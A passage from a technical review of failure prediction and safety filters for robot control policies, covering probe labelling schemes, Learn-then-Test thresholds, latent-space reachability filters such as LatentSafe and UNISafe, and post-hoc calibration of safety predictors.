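FailureSpot is clearly better for π₀ and π₀-FAST. For OpenVLA, SAFE is slightly ahead, but no detector classifies whole runs much better than chance. SAFE does worse here than in its own paper, where the MLP version scored 0.735 on unseen tasks with OpenVLA. One likely reason is that Ma and colleagues trained on three tasks and tested on seven, while *SAFE* trained on seven and tested on three. A probe probably needs training data from many different tasks to work on new ones.

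The automatic scores are not much use on their own. For π₀, an MLP trained only on them had a whole-run AUROC of 0.304 on unseen tasks, so it ranked most pairs of a failed and a successful run in the wrong order. An MLP trained only on the human labels reached 0.586.

### Training on the part before the failure

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to a different part of the labels, those for features recorded after a mistake. These features show what a failed run looks like, so a probe trained on them may learn to recognise failures but not to predict them. They train their own probe, VLA-TuG, only on features recorded before the mistake.

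VLA-TuG takes its features from the backbone, the part of the VLA that processes images and text. The backbone represents its input as many vectors of 2,048 numbers each. At every step, the probe separately averages the vectors for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers. An LSTM processes these joined vectors, and a small network turns the LSTM's state into a failure score. A second network predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, and a third links the state to a short description of the robot's current movement, but neither consistently improved detection. The probe has 6.6 million parameters, trains in about seven seconds and adds 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor.

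The team recorded two VLAs, π₀.₅ and GR00T-N1.7, on 228 simulated tasks, which gave 3,180 annotated runs. Another 399 runs came from 8 tasks on a real arm. Google's Gemini model labelled the videos for about one cent per failed run. It marked the kind of failure and the failure time. The failure time is the earliest moment when the decisive mistake becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, when a person would take over.

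Podolinsky and colleagues compared four ways of labelling a failed run. The next table shows how each one labels a run that fails after 10 seconds and ends after 20, with a warning window of 2.4 seconds. All steps of successful runs count as normal. The last column gives the resulting early-detection score, averaged over three kinds of unseen task in LIBERO-X, the larger of the two simulated benchmarks.

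| Labelling | 0–7.6 s | 7.6–10 s | 10–20 s | Early-detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset (VLA-TuG) | failing | failing | left out | 0.42 |
| Onset | normal | failing | left out | 0.34 |
| Trajectory (SAFE) | failing | failing | failing | 0.30 |
| Post-onset | normal | failing | failing | 0.24 |

The early-detection score is the share of failed runs in which the alarm comes no later than the failure, averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised the alarm at the first step of randomly chosen runs would score 0.20, so post-onset labels do barely better than chance. On the smaller benchmark, LIBERO-10, the differences were less clear. With π₀.₅, trajectory labels scored 0.52 on unseen tasks and pre-onset labels 0.48, but scores varied by more than this 0.04 gap from one split of the tasks to another.

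The best labelling on LIBERO-X thus marks even the first good seconds of a failed run as failing, although Ma and colleagues call such labels noise. It may work better because it changes what the probe estimates. A probe trained with onset labels learns whether the robot will fail within the next 2.4 seconds, while one trained with pre-onset labels learns whether the run will fail at all. If 30% of the runs that look a certain way after three seconds go on to fail, 30% of them are labelled "failing" at that point, and that share is the probability a predictor should estimate. But a probe trained this way can also learn only that some tasks are hard, which does not help with a new task. VLA-TuG's average score was 0.68 on familiar tasks and 0.42 on unseen ones.

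The three kinds of unseen task differ in how far they are from the training data. On individual new tasks, VLA-TuG scored 0.402 and SAFE's LSTM version 0.404. On new combinations of familiar skills and objects, VLA-TuG scored 0.470 and the LSTM 0.412, although SAFE's MLP version reached 0.462. When the team left a whole skill out of training, such as pushing buttons, VLA-TuG scored 0.390 and the LSTM 0.301. The paper's abstract reports this last difference as a 30% improvement, which is a relative gain; the absolute difference is 0.089. On unseen tasks with the real arm, the scores were only 0.258 and 0.251.

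FailureSpot scored between 0.20 and 0.26 on the same three simulated test sets, far below SAFE. Its code was not public, so Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, and they tested it on a different VLA. The low scores are still consistent with the results for post-onset labels, because FailureSpot also learns from steps after the mistake.

### Bounding false alarms and late detections together

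SAFE, Sentinel and FailureSpot all set their thresholds on successful runs. This bounds false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many failures they miss, since a detector that never triggers an alarm would meet any such bound. The driving alarm in the first section is instead calibrated on failed runs, which limits missed hazards but not false alarms.

*Learn then Test* (2021) shows how to bound several error rates at once. Podolinsky and colleagues use it to find a threshold that meets two targets, for example false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs and timely alarms in at least 35% of failed ones.

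The method treats each candidate threshold as unsafe until the calibration data show otherwise. Suppose a threshold causes no alarms in 27 successful runs. If its true false-alarm rate were 20%, this would happen with probability 0.8²⁷, or 0.24%. A similar calculation on the failed runs gives the probability of so few late or missed detections if the true rate of timely alarms were only 35%. The larger of the two probabilities is the threshold's p-value, and the threshold passes if that p-value is small enough.

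Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. VLA-TuG has 181 candidate thresholds and allows a total error probability of 10%. It divides this equally among 40 starting points, which leaves 0.25% for each, so the threshold in the example would just pass the false-alarm test. From each starting point, it tests successively higher thresholds and stops at the first that fails. With a probability of at least 90%, every threshold that passes meets both targets on runs exchangeable with the calibration runs. The method picks the passing threshold with the most timely alarms in the calibration data. If none passes, it abstains.

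Unlike a conformal guarantee, this guarantee therefore applies to the engineer's particular calibration set, with a 10% chance of failing because that set is unrepresentative. It also needs more data. The LIBERO-X calibration sets contained 66 to 90 successful runs. Certifying a false-alarm rate of 10% requires no false alarms in the smallest set and at most one in the largest. On the real arm, each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successful runs, so the lowest false-alarm rate that could be certified was about 35%, even with no false alarms.

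### Which guarantees held on unseen tasks

Unseen tasks are not exchangeable with the calibration runs, so neither target is guaranteed for them. Podolinsky and colleagues tested how often the targets held anyway, using 14 splits of the LIBERO-X tasks. Their paper describes the result in two ways. According to the abstract, the bounds on false alarms and missed detections both held in up to 86% of runs, where a "run" means one of the 14 splits. The list of contributions gives 40% to 86% for the false-alarm target alone. The table shows that the detailed results support the second description. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages, and its last column gives the largest number of splits in which both targets could have held.

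| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Splits certified | False-alarm target held | Early-detection target held | Both held, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
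| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The 86% figure covers only false alarms, where the method met its target in six of seven splits. It met both the false-alarm and early-detection targets in at most 75% of certified splits, and it abstained on between 4 and 7 of the 14 splits. At a false-alarm target of 10%, it could not certify even a 10% rate of early detection in half of the splits. The 14 splits also include repeats of the same unseen tasks, so these percentages are rough.

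The abstract compares this with "at most 21%" for the baselines, which is correct for a conformal threshold based on each run's highest score, at the targets in the table. The time-varying threshold that SAFE uses reached 29%. Much of the advantage seems to come from Learn-then-Test being more conservative. At a 20% target, it caused false alarms in 10.4% of successful runs on familiar tasks, compared with 19.2% for the highest-score conformal threshold. A designer can get a similar margin by giving the conformal method a stricter target. With a 10% target, it produced 15.6% false alarms and 35.3% early detections on unseen tasks. Learn-then-Test with a 20% target produced 15.5% and 37.0%, though only on the seven splits it certified.

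On familiar tasks, Learn-then-Test met both of its targets in every certified split, while the highest-score threshold met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of splits. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which allows some splits to exceed the target as long as the average does not. The more useful differences are that Learn-then-Test also bounds early detection and abstains when the data cannot support the targets.

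Because both rates are bounded, Podolinsky and colleagues can also bound the probability that an alarm is correct. For targets of 20% and 35%, that probability is at least 71%. This bound depends on how often the robot fails, and about 58% of the LIBERO-X runs were failures. If only 10% of runs failed, the same targets would give a lower bound of 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.18), or 16%, so about five in six alarms could be false.

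### Early and late alarms

A detector can score well over whole runs without predicting failure. *SAFE* computes its AUROC from the highest failure score in the entire run, so an alarm after the robot has dropped a cup counts as much as one before. In two of its examples on a real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. The per-step scores of Ma and colleagues are limited in a similar way, because their labels mark steps as failing only at or after the mistake. A detector can therefore get a perfect score by recognising failures already under way.

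Both papers also compare the average alarm time with the average failure time, but this can hide late alarms. If two runs fail at 10 seconds and the alarms come at 2 and 14 seconds, the average alarm is two seconds early, yet one failure comes without warning.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested how much timing matters by moving every failure time two seconds later and recomputing the scores without retraining. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with π₀.₅, the score for Sentinel's plan comparison rose from 0.36 to 0.53, and VLA-TuG's rose from 0.48 to 0.55. Many of the plan comparison's alarms evidently come within two seconds after the mistake. Agia acknowledges this limit, saying that Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them.

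VLA-TuG's definition of "early" is generous because it includes alarms raised in the same step as the mistake, which may leave no time to stop a moving arm. How much warning a robot needs depends on its speed and on the fallback.

### Task failure and danger

A robot can fail its task without endangering anyone, for example by hovering over the table until time runs out. It may also count as successful after knocking over a glass on its way to putting a plate in the rack. In Ma and colleagues' data, a run that goes wrong and then recovers counts as a success, whatever happened in between. Agia draws a related distinction between erratic behaviour, which can cause collisions and needs a fast alarm, and lack of progress, which does not need immediate intervention.

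A bound on missed failures is of limited use for safety because it counts all kinds of failure together. In 37% of the failed LIBERO-X runs, the robot acted on the wrong object, and in 14% it got stuck or made no progress. Only 11% fell into the category for knocking over, pushing away or dropping an object. A detector could miss all of these and still catch 89% of failures.

Predicting the kind of failure could help separate harmless cases from dangerous ones. On unseen simulated tasks, VLA-TuG's first guess was right 20% to 26% of the time, averaged over seven classes, compared with 14% for random guessing. Training the same probe on labels for collisions, spills or excessive force would be more direct, but it would require recordings of enough such events on many different tasks.

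## Learning which states can no longer be made safe

A safety predictor estimates whether the controller in use will fail. To prevent the failure, an operator also has to know whether any action can still avoid it. A car drifting toward the edge of the track may soon be too close and too fast for any steering command to keep it on the track, and an alarm at that point is useless. Reachability analysis, which the first section introduced for systems with a few known state variables, identifies the states from which no action can prevent failure. Recent work applies it to latent states learned from camera images.

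### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s toward a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. Let the margin ℓ be the distance to the wall, with negative values for positions beyond it, where the car has failed. If the car is 12 metres away, it can stop with 2 metres to spare, so V = 2. At 8 metres, full braking would still carry it 2 metres too far, so V = −2. The negative V means that the car is lost, even though ℓ is still positive.

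V satisfies an equation that links each state s to the next one:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a))}

The value V(s) is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the car can reach in one step. From 12 metres, one second of full braking leaves the car 4.5 metres from the wall at 5 m/s, where V is 2. One second of coasting leaves it 2 metres away at 10 m/s, where V is −8. Braking is better, so V(s) = min{12, 2} = 2.

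A safety filter uses these values to decide when to override the controller. If the controller proposes to coast at 12 metres, the next state would have a negative value, so the filter brakes instead. At 30 metres, coasting leads to a value of 10, so the filter does nothing. A positive V therefore means only that there is still time to intervene, and the controller may still behave unsafely.

### Reachability as a source of labels

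A designer may know the state and the dynamics during training but not once the controller is in use. *Decision Boundary Learning For Safe Vision-based Navigation* (Toufighi, 2024), a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University, uses this knowledge for an indoor robot. The robot's state has only four variables, two for position and one each for heading and speed. From the map of a building, Toufighi computes the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all states from which a collision is unavoidable, allowing for bounded disturbances to the robot's motion.

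A simulator then renders the robot's camera view from different positions. For each view, Toufighi samples waypoints that the robot could reach within six seconds, computes a smooth path to each, and labels a waypoint unsafe if its path enters the tube. A neural network is trained on these labels to predict the boundary between safe and unsafe waypoints from one colour image and the robot's speed. The robot needs no map when it uses the network. Toufighi demonstrated the method on a real robot in indoor environments that were not in the training data.

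This method doesn't require crashing robots or labelling images by hand. The labels also mark a path as unsafe as soon as it enters a lost state, even if the collision comes later. But the exact calculation covers only the training map, and the network may be wrong in a new building. The method is also limited to hazards that a map can show, so it does not cover spilling the contents of a bag.

### Latent safety filters

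Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, address failures such as spills, which are easy to recognise in an image but very hard to describe in equations. Their filter, LatentSafe, replaces the known parts of the calculation with learned ones. A world model encodes the camera images as a latent state z and predicts the next latent state z′ for any action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images labelled safe or failed, replaces the distance to the wall. The equation keeps its form:

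V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)}

In one experiment, z has 544 dimensions, far too many for a grid, so the team approximates V by reinforcement learning. They start from the latent state of a recorded image, use the world model to predict the results of different actions, and adjust V to fit the equation. Researchers call these predicted runs "imagined". For a simulated car, the team limited them to 25 steps because longer runs drift away from the data. The recordings must include some failures, but training V requires no new ones.

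To make training converge to a single solution, the team adds a discount factor γ below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)}

The discount introduces an error because it gives extra weight to how safe the present state is. Suppose ℓ is 1 in every safe state and −1 in every failed one, and a failure is permanent. A state k steps before an unavoidable failure should have a value of −1, but the discounted equation gives 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this value is positive seven steps before the failure, so a state that can no longer be made safe would be misclassified as safe. With γ = 0.9999, the value stays negative up to about 6,900 steps before the failure.

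At each step during deployment, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the controller's proposed action and computes V for that state. If V is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the robot takes the action chosen by a safety policy, which the team trains together with V to keep V as high as possible. The threshold should be zero in theory, but the team used 0.4 in a simulated task and 0.3 on a real arm to allow for numerical errors and delays.

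### Blocks and spilled sweets

The first test used a simulated car that moved at constant speed and had to steer around a circular obstacle. The system had only three state variables, so the team could compute the true V on a grid. LatentSafe, which used the images and the car's heading, got the sign of V right in 97.6% of states, compared with 98.0% for a value function trained on the true state. LatentSafe classified 1.4% of lost states as safe, compared with 5.0% for the true-state function, but it had more false alarms (2.7% compared with 1.0%). From 250 starting states where escape was possible, LatentSafe's safety policy avoided the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for the policy with access to the true state.

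In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not topple. The controller had been trained with a penalty for toppling, yet it still knocked over at least one red block in 36% of 50 runs. LatentSafe reduced this to 20%, and all the other runs succeeded. The team also tested SQRL, a filter that uses the same world model and classifier but learns the risk of a violation. SQRL had violations in 28% of runs with a loose risk threshold and 22% with a stricter one, but under the stricter threshold the robot left the task unfinished in 70% of runs. The 20% and 22% rates differ by only one run, so LatentSafe's clearer advantage is that the robot still finished its task.

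In one recorded run, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

The third test was on a real arm, which had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which were demonstrations that ended in a spill. The team deliberately trained an unsafe controller on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A second controller, trained on careful demonstrations, performed equally well with and without the filter. The reduction in spills is large, though 15 runs are too few for precise rates.

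The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It did not prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags but that the world model had not learned how the stiffer bags move.

### Why a positive value is not a proof

A latent V depends on a learned encoder, classifier and world model, and on an approximate solution of the equation. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance because each of these can introduce errors.

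*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish states only by the information the encoder keeps. If the encoder discards how much coffee is in a cup, the filter assigns the same value to a full cup and an empty one. A certificate for the latent state therefore does not automatically hold for the real system.

Averaging can also hide risk. When a world model predicts several possible outcomes, LatentSafe uses their average value. If an action has a 10% chance of leading to a value of −1 and a 90% chance of 0.5, the average is 0.35, so the action looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several samples as a more cautious alternative.

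V can also be inaccurate for the controller's actions, which the filter has to judge, because training covers only the safety policy's actions. Nakamura, Bishop, Man and colleagues (2025) found this in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. They wanted to replace the abrupt switch between policies, which can disrupt the robot's task, with gradual corrections.

Gaps in the world model's training data can make V too pessimistic or too optimistic. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the filter erred on the side of caution by classifying states as lost if only a right turn could save the car.

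### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

The more dangerous error is a safe prediction for a situation the world model has never encountered. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a car that has to avoid a region missing from the training data. When the world model predicted the result of driving into this region, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe place outside it. Reachability analysis makes such errors worse because it looks for the action with the best predicted outcome, so it can select an action whose prediction is wrongly optimistic.

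Their filter, UNISafe, counts a transition as a failure if the world model's uncertainty about it is too high. The team measures this uncertainty by training five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each outputs a normal distribution. The uncertainty score u is the entropy, or spread, of the combined distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. It is high when the separate distributions are narrow but differ from one another.

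For example, if two networks predict values 4 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 1, u is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each standard deviation is 4, u is only 0.12, because the expected noise accounts for most of the difference. UNISafe is thus meant to distinguish a lack of data from randomness that more data would not remove.

The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction on familiar runs, since nobody can collect a representative sample of unfamiliar situations. In a simulated block task, the team took the 95th percentile of u in each of 100 held-out runs and set ε to the 96th smallest of these values. With a probability of at least 95%, a new run from the same distribution has no more than 5% of its transitions above ε. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter detects unfamiliar transitions. In a test with a simulated car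 whose training data contained no failures, raising ε by 0.3 increased the share of lost states that UNISafe missed from 4.9% to 56.1%.

UNISafe then replaces the classifier's margin with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the state is a known failure or the uncertainty exceeds ε. The team trains V on this new margin, so the filter also avoids states that lead unavoidably into unfamiliar territory. If even the safety policy's action is too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for human help.

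Another car test used 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones as training data. LatentSafe classified 30% of lost states as safe, and UNISafe 5%. From 181 difficult starting states, LatentSafe kept the car safe 63% of the time and UNISafe 82%. Over all safe starting states, however, the rates were 98% and 97%. With 500 random drives, the two value functions were equally accurate, so UNISafe helps most where data are scarce.

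In the simulated block task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The team tested two controllers: Dreamer, trained by reinforcement learning, and Diffusion Policy, which imitated demonstrations. The harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that neither failed nor succeeded.

| Controller and version | No filter | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
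|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, standard | 41 / 1 | 30 / 1 | 20 / 8 |
| Diffusion Policy, standard | 44 / 4 | 51 / 7 | 15 / 28 |
| Dreamer, harder | 52 / 0 | 49 / 0 | 22 / 14 |
| Diffusion Policy, harder | 58 / 25 | 62 / 20 | 31 / 31 |

Diffusion Policy failed more often with LatentSafe than with no filter, so an override based on a wrong V can be worse than no override. UNISafe reduced failures in all four cases and had the highest rate of safe success, although more runs remained unfinished in each case. With Dreamer on the standard task, UNISafe overrode the controller about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. A simpler uncertainty score that did not separate out noise led to slightly fewer failures in that setting (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished.

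A real robot arm playing Jenga replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. Because every sequence was a known failure, this test does not measure unnecessary interventions.

### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The uncertainty score stayed low, and the car collided with an obstacle despite UNISafe.

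The same happened with ACoFi, a filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026). ACoFi adjusts its threshold according to how far V is from its training target. Cao and Bansal explain that V and its target can both come from the same faulty world model and therefore agree.

In their alternative, the filter measures the distance at each step between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder infers from the new image. Recent distances determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V it can find within that radius. When the world model is accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened and the filter steered the car away in time.

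The radius follows an adaptive form of conformal prediction. Let α be the share of errors that may exceed the radius, and let αₜ be the working value at step t. After each step,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the radius, and any other step raises it by 0.005. The two balance when one step in ten is a miss. This holds over a long run even without exchangeability. However, Cao and Bansal also cap the radius to keep the search close to realistic latent states, and their guarantee for the capped version requires a run exchangeable with the calibration runs. The guarantee covers prediction errors in the latent state, not collisions.

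### Specifying a hazard with an image

LatentSafe and UNISafe each learn one definition of failure, so changing it requires retraining V. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets on a certain part of a table. The filter encodes this image as z_c, and its value function V(z; z_c) takes both the current state and the unwanted one as inputs. The team trains V with random images from the world model's data as hazards, so it learns to handle many of them.

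The margin is the negative of the similarity between the latent states z and z_c. Raw latent states are poorly suited to this comparison, so a small extra network, the projector, first maps them to features in which similar failures are close together. Conformal prediction then uses pairs of images labelled as matching to set how similar two states must be to count as the same failure. The filter applies this threshold to V, but the guarantee holds only for the similarity score and would carry over exactly to V only if V were a perfect solution.

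Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a simulated car with 50 different hazard images. It misclassified 8.2% of lost states as safe, compared with 4.1% for a latent filter trained and tested on a single fixed obstacle. AnySafe's safety policy kept the car safe when starting from 92.4% of safe states, and the other filter's policy did so from 90.8%. Without the projector, AnySafe misclassified 48% of lost states as safe. But when V received only the projector's features instead of the full latent states, the safety policy's success rate fell from 92.4% to 50.4%. The projector had kept the car's position, which is enough to recognise a failure, but dropped its heading, which is needed to avoid one.

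A test on a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for one forbidden region. When the hazard image showed a place between two of these regions, only AnySafe recognised the danger. AnySafe still cannot handle an arbitrary picture, because it assumes the hazard image resembles those used to train the world model. The projector also needs more than yes-or-no labels. For the sweeping task, the similarity scores were based on the positions of the objects in 300 recorded runs. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores filters that take the constraint in words instead.

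## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

A latent safety filter only needs V to fall on the correct side of a threshold. A safety predictor that outputs a probability also has to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the moments it scores 0.9 turn out safe. Neural networks are rarely calibrated without a correction.

### Why a score of 0.9 can be wrong

The last layer of a typical predictor outputs two numbers, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". A function called softmax turns them into two positive numbers that add up to 1. If z is the difference between the two original numbers, the score for "safe" is

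s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90. The formula does not use any record of how often the car stayed safe, so the score may not be a true probability, even though it looks like one.

Training ties the scores only loosely to that record. The usual loss falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct label. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further by making z larger in magnitude, even if the network classifies new images no more accurately. The scores then end up too close to 0 or 1. Mao and colleagues found this pattern in their monolithic CNN for the racing car when predicting 100 steps ahead. Scores above 0.5 were too high, and scores below 0.5 were too low.

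Other parts of their method can add errors. Balanced training data train the network as if half of all futures were unsafe (see the second section). The team also adapts the image evaluator during use, with a small training step that makes its outputs more confident and more consistent across altered copies of an image. This step uses no labels, so the extra confidence may be unjustified.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

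Post-hoc calibration leaves the network unchanged and uses held-out labelled data to learn a function that converts scores into probabilities. In temperature scaling, this function divides z by a constant T. Suppose a network scores 40 held-out moments at 0.9, of which 30 turn out safe, and another 40 at 0.1, of which 10 turn out safe. The correct probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Dividing z by 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. Likewise, 0.1 becomes 0.25, so T = 2 corrects both scores. With real data, no T fits perfectly, and the designer picks the one with the lowest loss.

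Temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct the scores in the balanced-data example from the second section, where images that scored 0.5 were followed by a safe outcome 90% of the time. Logistic calibration can, because it also adds a constant to z. Adding 2.2 multiplies the odds by about nine, which turns 0.5 into 0.9.

Isotonic regression does not assume a formula. It finds the corrected values that are closest to the outcomes in squared error, on the condition that they never fall as the score rises. Here is an example with seven held-out moments, where 1 means safe:

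| Score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected value | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The outcomes fall from 1 to 0 between the scores 0.40 and 0.60, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.50. They fall again between 0.80 and 0.90. Averaging these two would give 0.50, which is less than the 1 at 0.70, so the method averages all three and gets 0.67. A new score of 0.90 therefore becomes 0.67. A score of 0.95 becomes 1 based on a single example, which shows why isotonic regression needs much more data than temperature scaling.

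Mao and colleagues tried seven calibration methods and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for each system. Isotonic regression worked best for the racing car. For the cart pole and the Donkey Car, the best method was an ensemble that averages several fits, which may depart slightly from a rising order.

### Calibration error before and after

The table shows the ECE of four of the eight predictors before and after correction, where k is the number of steps ahead.

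| Predictor | Racing car, k = 60 | Racing car, k = 180 | Cart pole, k = 30 | Donkey Car, k = 30 | Donkey Car, k = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic CNN | 0.0715 → 0.0079 | 0.1390 → 0.0090 | 0.7393 → 0.0057 | 0.0664 → 0.0292 | 0.2798 → 0.0745 |
| Monolithic LSTM | 0.1197 → 0.0054 | 0.1675 → 0.0119 | 0.2121 → 0.0176 | 0.1447 → 0.0958 | 0.3336 → 0.2075 |
| Composite LSTM | 0.0052 → 0.0002 | 0.0039 → 0.0007 | 0.5264 → 0.0119 | 0.1112 → 0.0405 | 0.2425 → 0.0320 |
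| Composite VQ-Transformer | 0.0144 → 0.0008 | 0.0515 → 0.0002 | 0.2589 → 0.0111 | 0.0661 → 0.0038 | 0.2209 → 0.1455 |

The correction lowered the ECE in 71 of 72 cases, spanning eight predictors and nine combinations of testbed and horizon. It helped least on the Donkey Car, where the monolithic LSTM's predicted probabilities at 90 steps were still off by about 21 percentage points on average. Part of the reason may be that the physical car had far fewer labelled examples than the simulators.

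Some of the uncorrected figures can't be right, so the largest improvements in the table are the least reliable. For any set of predictions, the square of the ECE is at most the Brier score, because the square of an average gap is never larger than the average of the squared gaps. Six of the 72 uncorrected results break this rule. For example, the article gives the CNN on the cart pole at 30 steps an ECE of 0.7393, which squares to 0.547, but a Brier score of 0.1895.

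### A bound for each bin

The ECE is one average over all predictions. Mao and colleagues also compute a margin of error c for each range of predictions, on a labelled dataset that they did not use to train the network or fit the correction.

They first divide this dataset into bins of examples with similar predicted chances. The bins are equal in size so that none has too few examples. Mao and colleagues used ten bins in 2023, so each bin held 6,000 of the racing car's 60,000 examples.

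The method draws N examples at random from each bin, with replacement, and repeats this M times. For the racing car, N was 1,000 and M was 200; for the cart pole, both were 100. For each resample, it calculates the mean predicted chance of staying safe, q, the share p of examples that stayed safe, and the gap δ = |q − p|. It uses averages because a single moment is either safe or unsafe, so it doesn't show a probability.

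Finally, they sort the M gaps from smallest to largest and set the bin's bound c to the gap whose rank is (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the rank rule of split conformal prediction, applied to resamples instead of runs. With M = 200 and α = 5%, the rank is 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, so c is the 191st smallest gap.

Suppose the predictions in one bin average 0.83 and 80% of its examples stayed safe. In resamples of 1,000 examples, the safe share varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Most gaps between the safe share and the average prediction are then between 0.01 and 0.05, and c is about 0.05. A new prediction of 0.83 becomes an interval from 0.78 to 0.88.

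The papers contain two errors that matter to anyone reproducing this method. The text of the 2025 article defines p as the share of examples that the network predicts to be safe, but its algorithm correctly uses the share that were actually safe. Under the definition in the text, p would be 1 in the example above, because every prediction near 0.83 counts as "safe", and the gap would be 0.17 whatever happened to the car. The 2023 and 2024 versions define p correctly, but the algorithm that Mao and colleagues published in 2024 uses the rank (M/2 + 1)(1 − α). With 200 gaps, this picks the 96th smallest, which covers only about half of them instead of 95%.

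### Coverage and width on the three testbeds

Mao and colleagues then checked how often the calibration error on test data stayed within the bound, against a target of 95%. The ± figures are presumably standard deviations.

| Testbed | Coverage | Mean bound |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 96.24% ± 4.75 | 0.0924 ± 0.0438 |
| Cart pole | 96.09% ± 5.71 | 0.0409 ± 0.0200 |
| Donkey Car | 98.52% ± 3.76 | 0.0628 ± 0.0296 |

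Average coverage is above the target on all three testbeds, but some individual results must have been below it. If all of them had been between 95% and 100%, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 2.5 points.

The bounds also differ widely between predictors, which the means do not show. The means for the racing car (0.0924) and the cart pole (0.0409) exactly match the averages of the bounds that Mao and colleagues list in the 2023 paper for six predictors at every horizon. The 2025 article tests a partly different set of predictors, so these two means probably describe the 2023 set.

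In the 2023 lists for the racing car, the bound averages 0.016 for the four monolithic predictors and 0.245 for the two composite ones. One composite LSTM had a bound of 0.03 at 20 steps and 0.41 at 200 steps. With a bound of 0.41, a predicted chance of 0.5 becomes an interval from 0.09 to 0.91, which is almost useless to an operator. Yet this predictor's ECE at 200 steps was only 0.001. Errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin, so the choice of bins may explain part of the discrepancy, and a low ECE alone is weak evidence of good calibration.

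### What the theorem covers

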